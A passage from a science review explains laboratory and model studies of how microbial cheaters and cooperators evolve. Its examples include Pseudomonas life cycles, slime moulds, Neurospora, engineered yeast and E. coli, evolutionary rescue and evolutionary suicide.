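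Hammerschmidt and colleagues ran a second regime that differed only in excluding cheaters at the end of the mat phase, so mat-formers started both phases of the cycle.

| After ten generations | Cheaters as propagules | Cheaters excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter mats left by a line, relative to a competitor | More than ancestral lines (p = 0.039) | More than ancestral lines (p < 0.0001) |
| Cells in each mat | Fewer (p = 0.003) | More (p = 0.036) |
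| Production of cheaters | Earlier and more reliable | Later and in fewer mats |

In the regime that excluded cheaters, lines improved because their cells had improved, whereas lines in the regime that included cheaters left more daughter mats even though each mat contained fewer cells. Hammerschmidt and colleagues take this as a sign that selection had begun to favour the success of the whole line over that of its cells, as must have happened when single cells first evolved into multicellular organisms.

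The evidence that the lines improved is modest. It comes from 14 evolved and 15 ancestral strains and only just reaches statistical significance. The researchers also imposed the life cycle by ending each phase, picking the founding colony and filling the empty places. Mats left alone might never evolve such a cycle, but once one exists, selection among lines can favour producing cheaters on time.

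The fittest line had evolved a genetic switch between mat-forming and free cells. A mutation in *mutS*, a DNA repair gene, made runs of the DNA letter G especially likely to gain or lose a letter. One such run lies in *wspR*, a gene that can turn on polymer production. Gaining a G disabled *wspR* and produced free cells, and losing it again restored mat-formers. When the researchers repaired *mutS*, the line switched more slowly and less reliably. The switch arose in only one line but spread to all eight places in its population.

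### A gene that mutates back and forth

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) followed this process for much longer. They kept four populations of eight lines each and required every line to alternate between mat-formers and free cells. At each switch they moved a single colony of the new type to fresh broth, so the next switch needed another mutation. Surviving lines again replaced those that failed.

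One population died out at the 48th switch, when none of its lines produced the required type and a second attempt also failed. In another population, 26% of lines failed per switch before the population adapted. If eight lines failed independently at that rate, all eight would fail together about once in 50,000 switches. The lines that died may have had a higher failure rate, but they were also related, because a replacement line is a copy of a surviving one and inherits its faults. A population that depends on replacement can therefore fill up with lines that share a weakness.

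The other three populations became better at switching. In two, lines with damaged DNA repair took over, and their mutation rates rose 300-fold and 350-fold across the genome. In the third, the increase was confined to one gene, *pflu0185*. Its product breaks down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production, so cells form mats when the gene is broken and live freely when it works.

The switch in *pflu0185* relies on a sequence of seven DNA letters near the start of the gene. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so one extra copy of the sequence shifts everything after it out of step, and the gene stops working. Losing the extra copy restores the gene, and so does gaining two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. DNA strands tend to slip when cells copy repeated sequences, so each added repeat makes the next change more likely. With five extra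 copies, mutations of this kind occurred in the gene more than 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor, while the mutation rate elsewhere did not change.

This solution took a long time to evolve. Barnett and colleagues identified 548 mutations in 84 genes of that population, and many lines failed. Some became free cells through mutations that destroyed the machinery for making cellulose, which a further mutation could rarely repair. The *Myxococcus* cheaters' chance of recovery also depended on how they had lost the ability to cooperate.

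As switching through the repeats became common, the failure rate fell from 26% to 10% per switch. Even at 10%, only about one line in 4,600 would get through 80 switches in a row without failing. The population reached 80 switches because surviving lines kept replacing those that failed. Barnett and colleagues report that all four populations would have gone extinct early without this replacement.

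They then made the task harder, starting 32 lines from a mat-former with one extra repeat and giving them 24 hours per switch in cultures a thirtieth of the usual size. Most lines produced free cells by dropping the extra repeat, and all of these failed at the next switch. Lines that had added repeats also produced free cells, and their descendants survived. After ten switches, the survivors had an average of eight extra copies. Since both kinds of mutation solved the immediate problem of producing free cells, only selection among lines could favour adding repeats over dropping one.

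Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived and expect such strict selection among lines to be limited in nature. They suggest that disease-causing bacteria come closest to facing it, because these bacteria must repeatedly change to survive a host's immune response and often pass through bottlenecks when they spread. Many of them carry similar repeats.

### Slime moulds kept well mixed

Every new mat in these life cycles grew from one colony, so it began without cheaters. In an experiment published in 2011, Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues instead mixed slime mould cells so thoroughly that a new cheater would almost always have cooperators around it.

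The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single amoebae that eat bacteria. When food runs out, the amoebae gather into a fruiting body. About 20% of them die to form a stalk, which lifts the others above the soil as spores. The stalk is the public good, and a clone can cheat by forming more than its share of the spores and less than its share of the stalk.

WashU's *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* describes how researchers let the descendants of one cell form fruiting bodies, collected the spores, spread about a million on fresh plates and repeated the cycle in 24 lines. Spreading so many mixed spores keeps relatedness low, meaning that the cells in a group are less likely to share a recent ancestor.

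The experiment ran for 31 rounds, or about 290 generations (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023, *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*). By the end, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor. (Strassmann, one of the biologists behind the experiment, gives 18 in her slides.) On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies alone, and in the worst line 69% could not. When the researchers mixed evolved cells with the ancestor, spore production fell rapidly as the share of these non-fruiting clones rose.

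None of the 24 lines collapsed, though they lost much of their ability to cooperate. Walker and colleagues later thawed spores from the final round of every line and sequenced them.

Cheating did not always coincide with the loss of fruiting bodies. Walker and colleagues found no non-fruiting clones in three of the lines that cheated, but did find them in three lines that did not cheat. Some cheaters may therefore still have been able to build a stalk when alone. A cheater of that kind can spread through a whole population without ending cooperation.

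Non-fruiting clones might also have spread because they were better at eating bacteria, so Walker and colleagues examined lines that had evolved without reaching the multicellular stage. Non-fruiting clones hardly increased in these lines, so their advantage must have come from the multicellular stage, most likely through cheating. The genomes also contain evidence of selection. Walker and colleagues found single-letter changes in 29 genes. *grlG*, which encodes a receptor, had ten of these changes and five larger alterations, while the other 28 genes had one single-letter change each.

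Disuse can still weaken some social abilities. *Reduced social function in experimentally evolved Dictyostelium* reports that lines with no opportunity to cheat or be cheated became less competitive in mixed groups, and that their slugs, the crawling clusters that precede fruiting bodies, migrated less well. A drop in social performance alone therefore doesn't show that cheaters have spread, so the comparison with lines evolved without a multicellular stage is important.

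Low relatedness does not always favour cheaters over the short term. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains and kept 12 populations at high relatedness and 12 at low relatedness for ten rounds. One strain won in every high-relatedness population, and three strains dominated every low-relatedness one. The winners contributed their fair share to the stalk. They succeeded mostly because they produced many spores and had a short single-celled stage. Unlike Kuzdzal-Fick's lines, these populations started with strains that already differed in growth and had only ten rounds for new cheaters to arise.

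### A cheater that shortens the stalk

High relatedness can keep cheaters from spreading even when mutation produces them. *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* (Gilbert, Foster and colleagues, 2007) reports that a non-fruiting mutant severely damaged cooperation when relatedness was low but did not spread when relatedness was high. Fruiting bodies in nature consist mostly of close relatives, and biologists have never found an obligate cheater of this amoeba in the wild.

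Inglis, Ryu and colleagues (2017), in *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?*, raised relatedness by controlling how amoebae grew and dispersed. High relatedness was enough to stop cheaters from spreading, while low relatedness let them increase. Unexpectedly, cheaters increased most where relatedness should have been intermediate. Letting each clone grow outward in its own patch raises relatedness, but it also allows cheaters to spread if they simply grow faster. Partial separation can therefore be worse than none, depending on how the cheaters gain their advantage.

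One cheater from this work, EC2, evolved from a wild strain under thorough mixing and cannot form working fruiting bodies alone. In *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success*, researchers mixed EC2 with its ancestor in proportions from 0 to 100%. Stalks were about 1.6 millimetres tall without cheaters and 0.13 millimetres shorter for every 10% of cheaters in the starting mixture.

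Stalks shortened steadily across the whole range of EC2 frequencies, which suggests that EC2 withholds its own cells from the stalk and leaves its partners' behaviour unchanged. If EC2 forced its partners to do all the stalk-building, it could make up 80% of a group before the stalk got any shorter, because a normal group puts only about 20% of its cells into the stalk.

In the laboratory, a short stalk did EC2 no harm, because the researchers collected and moved fruiting bodies by hand. In soil, the spores depend on passing insects and other small animals to carry them. In an earlier experiment, fruit flies carried fewer spores from fruiting bodies with flattened stalks. Nobody measured dispersal from the shortened stalks, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown. If it is large, EC2 would suffer in nature along with the cooperators it exploits, and moving the fruiting bodies by hand would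 have hidden this limit on cheaters.

### A fungus whose nuclei cheat

The slime mould experiment had no matching lines evolved at high relatedness for comparison. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) reports that comparison in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*.

A *Neurospora* colony is a network of fine threads. Neighbouring colonies can fuse, and nuclei from both then move through parts of the shared network. The nuclei are therefore the individuals that cooperate or cheat. The public good is the fungal body, which must grow before it can produce spores. A cheating nucleus contributes less to the body but gets more copies of itself into the spores.

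Bastiaans and colleagues grew eight lines of a normal strain, which could fuse, and eight of a mutant strain that could not. They spread the spores densely and evenly, so the normal strain formed one shared colony per tube, while each mutant spore grew into a separate colony. They moved 1% of the spores to a fresh tube twice a week. After 31 transfers (at least 205 generations), spore production had fallen in all eight lines that could fuse, to a third of the ancestor's level on average. It had not changed significantly in the lines that could not fuse.

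All eight lines that could fuse contained at least one type that made few spores when grown alone. Most of these types gained share when the researchers mixed each separately with nine times as many ancestral spores. The cheaters succeeded mainly by reducing the ancestor's spore production, not by making more spores of their own.

The two treatments used different strains, so fusion might not have caused the difference. To check, Bastiaans and colleagues paired two of the cheaters with an ancestral strain that could not fuse with them, and the cheaters lost their advantage. They still did better than their poor spore production alone would predict, so they may also have used enzymes or cell contents that leaked from their neighbours.

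The researchers then continued the experiment for another ten transfers. In the lines that could fuse, the share of types with low spore production changed as follows:

| Line | After 31 transfers | After 41 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 87% | 36% |
| 10 | 28% | 16% |
| 11 | 32% | 21% |
| 12 | 52% | 9% |
| 13 | 63% | 100% |
| 14 | 19% | 10% |
| 15 | 16% | 5% |
| 16 | 15% | 38% |

The share fell in six lines, and cooperators disappeared from only one. Tests on lines 10 and 13 help explain the difference. In line 10, the cheater had an advantage only when rare and lost share when very common. In line 13, it had an advantage at every starting proportion. Cooperators in some lines may also have evolved resistance, but Bastiaans and colleagues did not test this.

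Three of the eight lines that could not fuse still contained poor spore producers, whose shares rose from 4%, 12% and 48% to 10%, 28% and 53% over the last ten transfers. Nobody tested whether these types were cheaters. Average spore production in these lines was still normal at transfer 31, but it may not have stayed normal, because the poor producers became more common afterwards.

### Why losing spores did not kill the lines

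None of the *Neurospora* lines died out. Even line 13, where the cheaters reached fixation, was still producing spores after 41 transfers. The mutants can reproduce without cooperators, although Bastiaans and colleagues call them obligate cheaters. When grown alone, a typical mutant from line 13 made about 7 times fewer spores than the ancestor, and one from line 10 made about 64 times fewer. An ancestral tube produced at least 100 million spores, so a 64-fold loss would leave more than a million, and transferring 1% of those would put over ten thousand spores into the next tube.

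The slime mould lines also normally produced far more spores than they needed to start the next round. They went through about 290 generations in 31 rounds, or just over nine doublings per round, which is enough to turn a million amoebae into roughly 650 million. If 80% of those normally become spores, a line that made only 1% of its usual number would still have about five million, and the researchers needed only one million to start the next round. A large fall in cooperation could therefore last for many rounds without any line running out of spores.

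That margin would not protect a slime mould line once non-fruiting clones reached fixation, because many of these clones make no spores alone and a line made up only of such clones would die at the next transfer. The highest share of non-fruiting clones in any line was 69%. Nobody continued the lines to find out whether these clones would level off, as most of the *Neurospora* cheaters did, or take over, as the cheaters did in *Neurospora* line 13.

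## How a crash can save cooperators, and when it does not

None of the slime mould or *Neurospora* lines shrank enough to need rescuing. When a population does crash and few cells remain, it can recover if a helpful mutation appears in time or if the cheaters happen to die out before the cooperators.

"Recovery" can mean three things. The population may survive without cooperation, for instance because cheaters acquire a mutation that lets them do without the public good. Cooperators may survive while the cheaters die out. Or cooperation may disappear and then evolve again, as it did when Phoenix arose from a *Myxococcus* cheater.

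### A race between decline and mutation

If conditions change and a population starts to shrink at a steady rate, evolutionary rescue requires a mutation that allows growth under the new conditions. The mutation has to appear before the last cell dies, and the mutant has to establish, meaning that it leaves enough descendants that chance deaths are unlikely to eliminate them all. Many helpful mutants fail to establish because the first mutant cell dies before it divides.

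Let N₀ be the population's size when the decline begins, r the rate at which it shrinks, μ the rate at which each cell produces rescuing mutants, and p the probability that a mutant establishes. The population produces μN₀/r rescuing mutants on average before it dies out, of which pμN₀/r establish. If mutations occur independently, the probability that at least one establishes is

probability of rescue = 1 − e^(−pμN₀/r)

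In an invented example, a population of ten million cells shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per hour, halving about every seven hours. Each hour, one cell in a hundred million produces a rescuing mutant, so the population produces one on average before it dies out. If mutants divide at a rate of 0.5 per hour and die at 0.3, a standard result for random births and deaths gives the chance that a mutant's lineage survives as p = 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. The probability of rescue is then 33%. This probability falls to 4% if the population starts with a tenth as many cells, and rises to 55% if the population shrinks half as fast.

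The formula leaves out mutants that were already present when the decline began. It also assumes that a lone mutant's descendants can grow without help, which may not be true if the cells depend on a public good.

### Yeast that adapts to scarcity

Waite and Shou (2012, *Adaptation to a new environment allows cooperators to purge cheaters stochastically*) engineered a yeast system without the known defences against cheating. One cooperator strain needs the nutrient lysine and releases another nutrient, adenine. Its partner needs adenine and releases lysine. The cheater needs lysine and releases nothing, so it competes with the first cooperator for the partner's lysine. Neither cooperator can use the nutrient it releases, so it gains nothing by keeping some back, whereas yeast that breaks down sucrose benefits from keeping some of the sugar.

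Waite's doctoral dissertation, *Environmental Stress Can Favor Cooperation by Triggering an Adaptive Race* (2013), reports that with plenty of lysine, the cheater had a 1.8% fitness advantage over the cooperator it competed with. That should have given cheaters a lead of no more than about 2:1 after 40 generations.

Waite mixed the three strains in equal numbers and divided the mixture among twelve tubes. Some cultures grew as fast as cultures without cheaters, while others slowed or stopped growing. After about 450 hours, the fast cultures contained an average of 16 lysine-requiring cooperators for every cheater. In the slow cultures, most cells were dead or dying, and cheaters outnumbered the lysine-requiring cooperators by 280 to 1. Cooperators came to dominate 31 of the 64 cultures that started with equal numbers of the original strains.

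The two types had behaved almost identically for the first 60 hours. Waite estimated that in a culture where cooperators won, a single mutant cell present at the start had doubled every 3.4 hours, while ordinary cells doubled every 18.5 hours. At these rates, the mutant could leave about 12 million descendants in 80 hours, and an ordinary cell about 20.

By sequencing genomes, Waite found 17 different mutations in five genes. Most of the mutations probably help the cell take up lysine, which would explain why the mutants grew so fast. Six were in *ECM21*, which cells use to remove lysine transporters from their surface. When he put a shortened *ECM21* into the original strains, nearly all the cells could grow at a lysine concentration too low for their ancestors. Most evolved strains grew more slowly than their ancestors when lysine was plentiful, which explains why such mutants were rare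 at the start.

Any cell that needed lysine could benefit from these mutations, whether or not it released adenine. The gain was so much larger than the cheater's 1.8% advantage that the outcome depended almost entirely on which type had the best mutation. Waite calls this an "adaptive race". When cooperators win, their cooperative trait spreads along with the helpful mutation, which is called genetic hitchhiking. Hammarlund, Connelly and colleagues (2016) also explore this process in populations adapting to stress, in *The evolution of cooperation by the Hankshaw effect*.

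Waite tested this explanation by varying the starting ratio of cooperators to cheaters. If both types draw on the same pool of mutations, the odds that cooperators win should match that ratio, and they did. He also grew evolved strains with the original ones:

| Strains competing for lysine | Cultures that cooperators came to dominate |
|---|---|
| Original cooperators and original cheaters | 31 of 64 |
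| Cooperators that had won a race, against original cheaters | 41 of 42 |
| Original cooperators, against cheaters that had won a race | 0 of 48 |
| Original cooperators, against cheaters that had lost a race | 0 of 12 |

The last row shows that even the losers had improved. They had lost to a better mutant, not because they had failed to adapt.

An adapted cooperator can still produce a cheater by mutation, and that cheater will be just as well adapted. To test what happens then, Waite built matching cooperators and cheaters from two evolved strains and raced them again. Cooperators won 11 cultures, cheaters won 4, and 2 had no clear winner after about 2,000 hours. In a control with matching pairs built from the original strain, cooperators won only 2 of 12. If each side were equally likely to win, cooperators would win two or fewer only about 2% of the time, so these control pairs may have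 differed in some way besides adenine release.

*Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* reports similarly unpredictable results when strains of this kind grew on agarose pads that researchers periodically mixed. The unpredictability therefore does not require liquid culture.

The race itself does not favour cooperators. If cheaters make up 90% of the competing cells, they should win about nine races in ten. Cooperation becomes more common only among surviving cultures, because the cultures in which cheaters win die out.

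A mutation would also be less likely to save cooperators if cheating brought a larger benefit. In the fitted model of the *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* chemostat, cheaters had a growth advantage of up to 125%, so a cooperator would need an exceptionally beneficial mutation to overcome it.

### An adaptation that delays collapse

Something similar can happen in *P. aeruginosa*. Asfahl, Walsh and colleagues (2015), in *Non-social adaptation defers a tragedy of the commons in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, found that a non-social adaptation made populations more tolerant of cheating and postponed the tragedy. Such an adaptation directly benefits the cell that has it and not its neighbours.

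One non-social adaptation that evolves when these bacteria feed on protein is the loss of *psdR*, a gene that limits the uptake and processing of the small fragments that proteases release. A cell without it gets more out of the same digested protein, so a population can persist with less protease and tolerate more cheaters. The loss may also benefit other cells, because *psdR* mutants seem to make more of the public goods that quorum sensing controls.

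Such an adaptation can only delay a collapse, because any cheater that descends from an adapted cooperator inherits it. Longer-lasting protection requires some cooperators to escape to places the cheaters have not reached.

### How cooperators can lose at every site and gain overall

Cooperators can lose share at every site and still gain share in the whole population if the sites with more cooperators grow faster. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

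Suppose two sites each hold 100 cells. At site A, where cooperators are common, they multiply by 10 and cheaters by 12. At site B, where cooperators are rare, they only replace themselves, while cheaters multiply by 1.2.

| | Cooperators and cheaters at the start | Cooperators and cheaters after growth | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 90 and 10 | 900 and 120 | Falls from 90% to 88% |
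| Site B | 10 and 90 | 10 and 108 | Falls from 10% to 8% |
| Both sites | 100 and 100 | 910 and 228 | Rises from 50% to 80% |

Cheaters grow 20% faster than cooperators at both sites. But most cooperators live at site A, where both types do well, and most cheaters live at site B, where both do badly. If each site had started with 50 of each type, the cheaters' share would have risen at both sites and overall.

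The gain is temporary if the sites stay separate, because cheaters will eventually take over site A too. Cooperators need new sites that contain few or no cheaters. A crash can provide such sites, since a site founded by a single cell contains only cooperators or only cheaters.

### A simulation with 144 sites

In *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation*, Waite, Cannistra and Shou (2015) simulated sets of 144 sites, each with room for about a million cells. Cooperators released food that both types needed, and cheaters grew faster than cooperators at any food level. The program treated every birth, death, mutation and move as a chance event, which matters when only a few cells are left. In the main version, every site started with 50,000 cooperators, 50,000 cheaters and no food.

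Without migration, cooperators died out in all 131 sets. In most sets, they disappeared from every site before the cheaters did, and the cheaters then starved, leaving no living cells after about 200 hours. Occasionally, some cooperators at a site outlived the last cheater. They multiplied again, but mutation later produced new cheaters, and the population there crashed a second time.

The results changed when each cell had a one in ten million chance per hour of moving to a randomly chosen site. Cooperators then survived in 15 of 133 sets. In one example, they died out before the cheaters at 143 sites and outlived them at only one, then spread from there to sites that the cheaters had emptied. A cheater that arrived at a site alone starved, but a lone cooperator could live on the food it released, and it founded a lasting population 41% of the time.

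Having many sites made a rare accident much more likely to happen somewhere. If cooperators outliving the cheaters at one site had always been enough to save a set, 15 successes in 133 would imply that they did so at only about one site in 1,200. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because some of these accidents probably did not lead to lasting recovery, but a single population would still almost certainly have died.

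### Why migration must be neither too rare nor too common

At the migration rate that saved some of the sets, a full site of a million cells sends out about one migrant every ten hours. Mutation turns a cooperator there into a cheater about as often, so the cooperators need to establish colonies elsewhere before the new cheaters ruin the site.

Suppose a full site lasts 500 hours before it crashes. It would send out about 50 migrants in that time. At a hundredth of the migration rate, it would have about a 40% chance of sending out at least one, and that migrant might land on an occupied site or die. At a hundred times the rate, it would send out about 5,000, but cheaters would spread just as widely and quickly reach every new cooperator colony. The 144 sites would then behave like one well-mixed population.

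This pattern may not always hold. An earlier model in Waite's dissertation had 100 sites and deadlier conditions where cheaters were common. At the highest migration rate, cooperators took over in every run. Nearly all the cells died first, and at a few sites the last cheater moved away while the last cooperator stayed. That result needed an extreme death rate, but it suggests that the best migration rate depends on how severe the crash is.

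### Why sites should not all crash together

Empty sites help cooperators only if some cooperators are still alive elsewhere to colonize them. This led to a surprising result when Waite and colleagues left half the sites empty at the start. Cooperation survived more often when the occupied sites began with equal numbers of cooperators and cheaters than when they began with cooperators alone.

When there were no cheaters at the start, cooperators filled all the sites at about the same time. New cheaters then arose at every site and spread at a similar pace, so all the sites crashed together. When cheaters were present from the start, the occupied sites crashed early, and what happened at the others depended on which type of migrant reached them and when. Because the sites crashed at different times, surviving cooperators had empty sites to move into.

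Early cheaters did not always help cooperation survive. When all the sites were occupied at the start, it survived more often if there were no cheaters initially.

The simulation also tested versions of the adaptive race. Cooperation survived more often when each site started with one cooperator and one cheater already adapted to low food than when it started with no adapted cells. Starting with 20 or 200 adapted cells per site did not improve survival. Adapted cells multiplied once food became scarce, so their descendants came to dominate. With only one adapted cell of each type per site, the adapted cheater was almost certain to die before the adapted cooperator at one or more of the 144 sites.

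### A test in engineered bacteria

*Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues, 2017) tested recovery through small groups in engineered *Escherichia coli*. The cooperator makes a signal molecule, the public good, that switches on a gene for tolerating the antibiotic gentamicin. The cheater responds to the signal but does not make it. When there is too little signal, the antibiotic kills the cells rather than just slowing their growth.

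In each round, the researchers spread bacteria across the wells of a plate and let them grow and make signal for 15.5 hours. They then added gentamicin, counted the survivors and pooled the results. In the first round, each well started with about 10,000 cells, so all the wells had nearly the same mixture. Fewer cells survived when cooperators made up a smaller share.

Next, they followed two populations that started with 20% cooperators, one given a medium dose and the other a high dose. The high dose caused a much larger crash. The share of cooperators did not rise much during this round, but so few cells remained that many wells in the next round would receive only one or a few. If 20% of the cells are cooperators, a well founded by one cell has a 20% chance of containing only cooperators. With two founding cells, the chance is 4%, and with ten it is about one in ten million.

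Wells containing only cooperators tolerated the second dose much better than wells containing only cheaters. Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues combined the results for the population that had crashed hardest and found that both the total number of cells and the cooperators' share usually increased. The larger crash had therefore created better conditions for recovery.

The experiment supports the main steps in the argument but did not cover a full cycle from cheater invasion to recovery. The researchers set the share of cheaters instead of letting cheaters spread, and the antibiotic caused the deaths. Most of the evidence from the second round comes from wells that held a single type, although they also followed some complete mixed sets of wells, which recovered.

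A few cells survived because they mutated to resist gentamicin. Resistance can let a population of cheaters survive without the signal, but it does not save cooperation. Resistant mutants appeared more often in large populations and at lower doses, so they are less likely to explain the recovery after the severe crash.

### Why cheaters can make rescue nearly impossible

*Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* (Goldberg and Friedman, 2021) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It simulates well-mixed populations in which a lasting outside stress, such as higher temperature, raises the death rate until the original cells can no longer replace their losses. A mutation can make cells grow fast enough to survive, but even the mutants decline if the number of cooperating cells falls below a critical size.

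A mutant therefore has to arise early enough for its descendants to reach the critical size before the original cells fall below it. The time available is roughly

window for rescue = (time for the original cells to fall to the critical size) − (time for one mutant to multiply to the critical size)

In the earlier invented example, the original cells shrink at 0.1 per hour and the mutants grow at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per hour. The window then depends on the critical size and the number of cooperators at the start:

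| Cooperators at the start | Critical size | Time for original cells to fall to it | Time for one mutant to reach it | Window for rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | 69 hours | 46 hours | 23 hours |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 46 hours | 58 hours | None |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 7 hours | 46 hours | None |

In the first row, the limited window lowers the probability of rescue only from 33% to 30%, because about 90% of mutants arise in the first 23 hours, when the population is largest. In the other two rows, even a mutant that arises immediately is too late, so a higher mutation rate would not help. Only mutants that were already common before the stress could save these populations.

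The third row shows the effect of cheaters. As in Sanchez and Gore's yeast, cheaters have the advantage when cooperators are plentiful and lose it when cooperators are scarce, so the number of cooperators stays near the critical size even before the stress begins.

When both cooperators and cheaters adapted in the simulations, competition from the cheaters pushed the cooperators below the critical size, and both died out. Populations survived only when cooperators adapted and cheaters did not, and only if the cooperators had a growth advantage of orders of magnitude at low density.

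### How both conclusions can be right

The studies differ in three main assumptions: how the population is divided, what causes the stress, and what has to happen for cooperators to recover.

| Study | Population | Stress | What saves the cooperators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waite and Shou | Separate, well-mixed yeast cultures | Scarce lysine | A cooperator has the best mutation | Cooperators won 31 of 64 cultures |
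| Waite and colleagues | 144 simulated sites with migration | Food shortage caused by cheaters | Cheaters die out first at one site, and cooperators spread from it | Cooperators survived in 15 of 133 sets |
| Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues | Separate wells, pooled after each round | Antibiotic | Some wells start with cooperators alone | Population usually recovered after a severe crash |
| Goldberg and Friedman | One well-mixed simulated population | Higher death rate from an outside cause | A cooperator mutant multiplies to the critical size in time | Almost no rescue when cheaters are present |

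Goldberg and Friedman's model leaves out the chance events that save cooperators in the simulation with 144 sites. Mutation is the only random process in the model, so the last few cheaters cannot die out by chance while some cooperators survive. The model also has no empty sites where a few cooperators could start again. Goldberg and Friedman acknowledge that spatial structure might make rescue more likely.

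Whether cooperators need a mutation to recover depends on the source of the stress. When cheaters cause the food shortage, ordinary cooperators can recover as soon as the cheaters are gone. Ordinary cooperators can also survive gentamicin if they make enough signal, so neither recovery requires evolutionary rescue in the strict sense. Under Goldberg and Friedman's outside stress, removing the cheaters would not be enough, because the original cooperators would still die faster than they reproduced.

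Small groups help only if a few cooperators can support themselves. When Waite and colleagues cut the amount of food each cooperator released to an eighth of its usual level, a lone cooperator could no longer found a population, and cooperation never survived. In a species whose cells need thousands of neighbours, splitting the survivors into small groups could kill them sooner. Adaptation to scarcity can lower the number of cells needed, though. Cultures with Waite's evolved lysine-requiring yeast could start from less than a third of the cell density that the original strains needed.

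In an experiment that Waite describes in his dissertation, Benjamin Kerr's laboratory grew protease-producing *P. aeruginosa* and cheaters in separate, short-lived groups that formed at random. Cooperation persisted only when antibiotics forced both types to adapt. Waite suggests that isolated cooperators produced more helpful mutants because they could grow, while isolated cheaters could not. The researchers were still testing this explanation when he wrote.

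## What separates collapse from coexistence

A crash can give cooperators a chance to recover, but many of the populations described so far never crashed. Since the 1990s, biologists have used models of evolutionary suicide to work out when selection can destroy a population. Their main result is that selection can usually drive a population extinct only if its size drops suddenly to zero rather than dwindling gradually. Most of these models concern animals and plants, but the result helps explain the microbes too.

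### Deterioration, collapse and suicide

Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, distinguish three ways in which selection can harm a population. The mildest is deterioration. In a 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams, larger individuals win contests, but the environment supports fewer of them. Selection keeps increasing body size, and the population keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so only chance can drive it extinct. Similarly, each tree gains by growing above its neighbours, so all of them end up putting energy into wood instead of seeds.

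In an evolutionary collapse, the population suddenly falls to a much smaller size at which it can still persist, whereas evolutionary suicide and a "collapsing tragedy" both end in extinction. A suicide model by Gyllenberg and Parvinen also gives larger individuals an advantage, but it adds an Allee effect, meaning that individuals do worse when too few others are around. The Allee effect creates a critical density like the one that Dai and colleagues measured in yeast.

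In a second 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams, prey that spend less time looking for food breed more slowly but are safer. As the prey become more timid, predators catch fewer of them and more predators are out searching, so looking for food becomes even more dangerous. Selection then favours still more timid prey, until the population crashes. *Evolutionary suicide of prey* (Vitale and Kisdi, 2018) calls this model the earliest example of evolutionary suicide.

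The trap works only if the predators have other food. If they eat nothing else, their numbers fall along with the prey's, and evolutionary suicide no longer occurs in the model. A chemostat pump resembles predators with other food because it removes the same fraction of cells however few remain.

### Why a gradual decline usually stops short of zero

A small model with invented numbers shows why the sudden drop matters. Let x be the amount of public good that each member of a population makes, y the amount that a rare mutant makes, and N the population's density. In the first version, a cell can live on what it makes itself, and the mutant's growth rate is

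(y − 1) − N + 2N(x − y)

The first term is how fast a lone cell would grow. The second is the effect of crowding. The third is what the mutant gains by making less than its neighbours, which increases with the number of neighbours. If all cells make the same amount, the third term disappears and the population settles at N = x − 1, which declines smoothly to zero as production falls to 1. Dieckmann and Ferrière use the same equation for population size to represent a typical smooth decline near extinction.

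In the second version, a cell depends on what the whole population makes, and the mutant's growth rate is

xN − N² − 0.1y − 0.8

Here xN is the benefit from the shared good, N² the effect of crowding, 0.1y the growth lost by making the good, and 0.8 the rate of death or dilution.

| Production per cell (x) | Density, first version | Selection favours | Density, second version | Selection favours |
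|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.00 | Less production | 2.57 | Less production |
| 2.5 | 1.50 | Less production | 1.97 | Less production |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | Less production | 1.00 | Less production |
| 1.9 | 0.90 | Less production | Extinct | – |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | No change | Extinct | – |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | More production | Extinct | – |

In the first version, selection reduces production to 1.5 and no further. As the population thins out, a cell has fewer neighbours to exploit, so its growth depends more on what it makes itself. Close to extinction, every cell is effectively alone, so a mutant that makes less than 1 cannot survive or spread.

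In the second version, the population still has a density of 1.0 when production reaches 2.0. A mutant that makes 1.9 can use the good this dense population supplies, and it grows at a rate of 0.01 while the other cells only replace themselves. Once the mutant has taken over, cells make too little of the good to sustain the population at any density, and it dies out. The second version also has a critical density, which rises from 0.43 to 1.0 as production falls from 3 to 2. At a production of 2 it equals the normal density, and below 2 neither density exists.

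The same contrast appears when a cheater that makes nothing invades cooperators that make 3 each. In the first version, the population settles at equal numbers of both types and a quarter of its original density. In the second version, the cheater grows faster than the cooperators by 0.3 at every density, and the population goes extinct.

As cheaters spread, their advantage over cooperators may reverse. If this happens while there are still enough cooperators to replace the population's losses, the two types can coexist. If cooperators become too few first, the population collapses.

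### What the proof assumes

Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2002), in *Evolutionary suicide and evolution of dispersal in structured metapopulations*, showed that in a model of populations linked by migration, suicide requires a sudden drop. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, extended the work to other kinds of population and added that a sudden drop is not enough. A mutant's growth must also depend directly on the residents' trait, as it does in the second version above, where x appears in the mutant's growth rate. They identified a class of age-structured models that lack this dependence, so suicide cannot occur in them.

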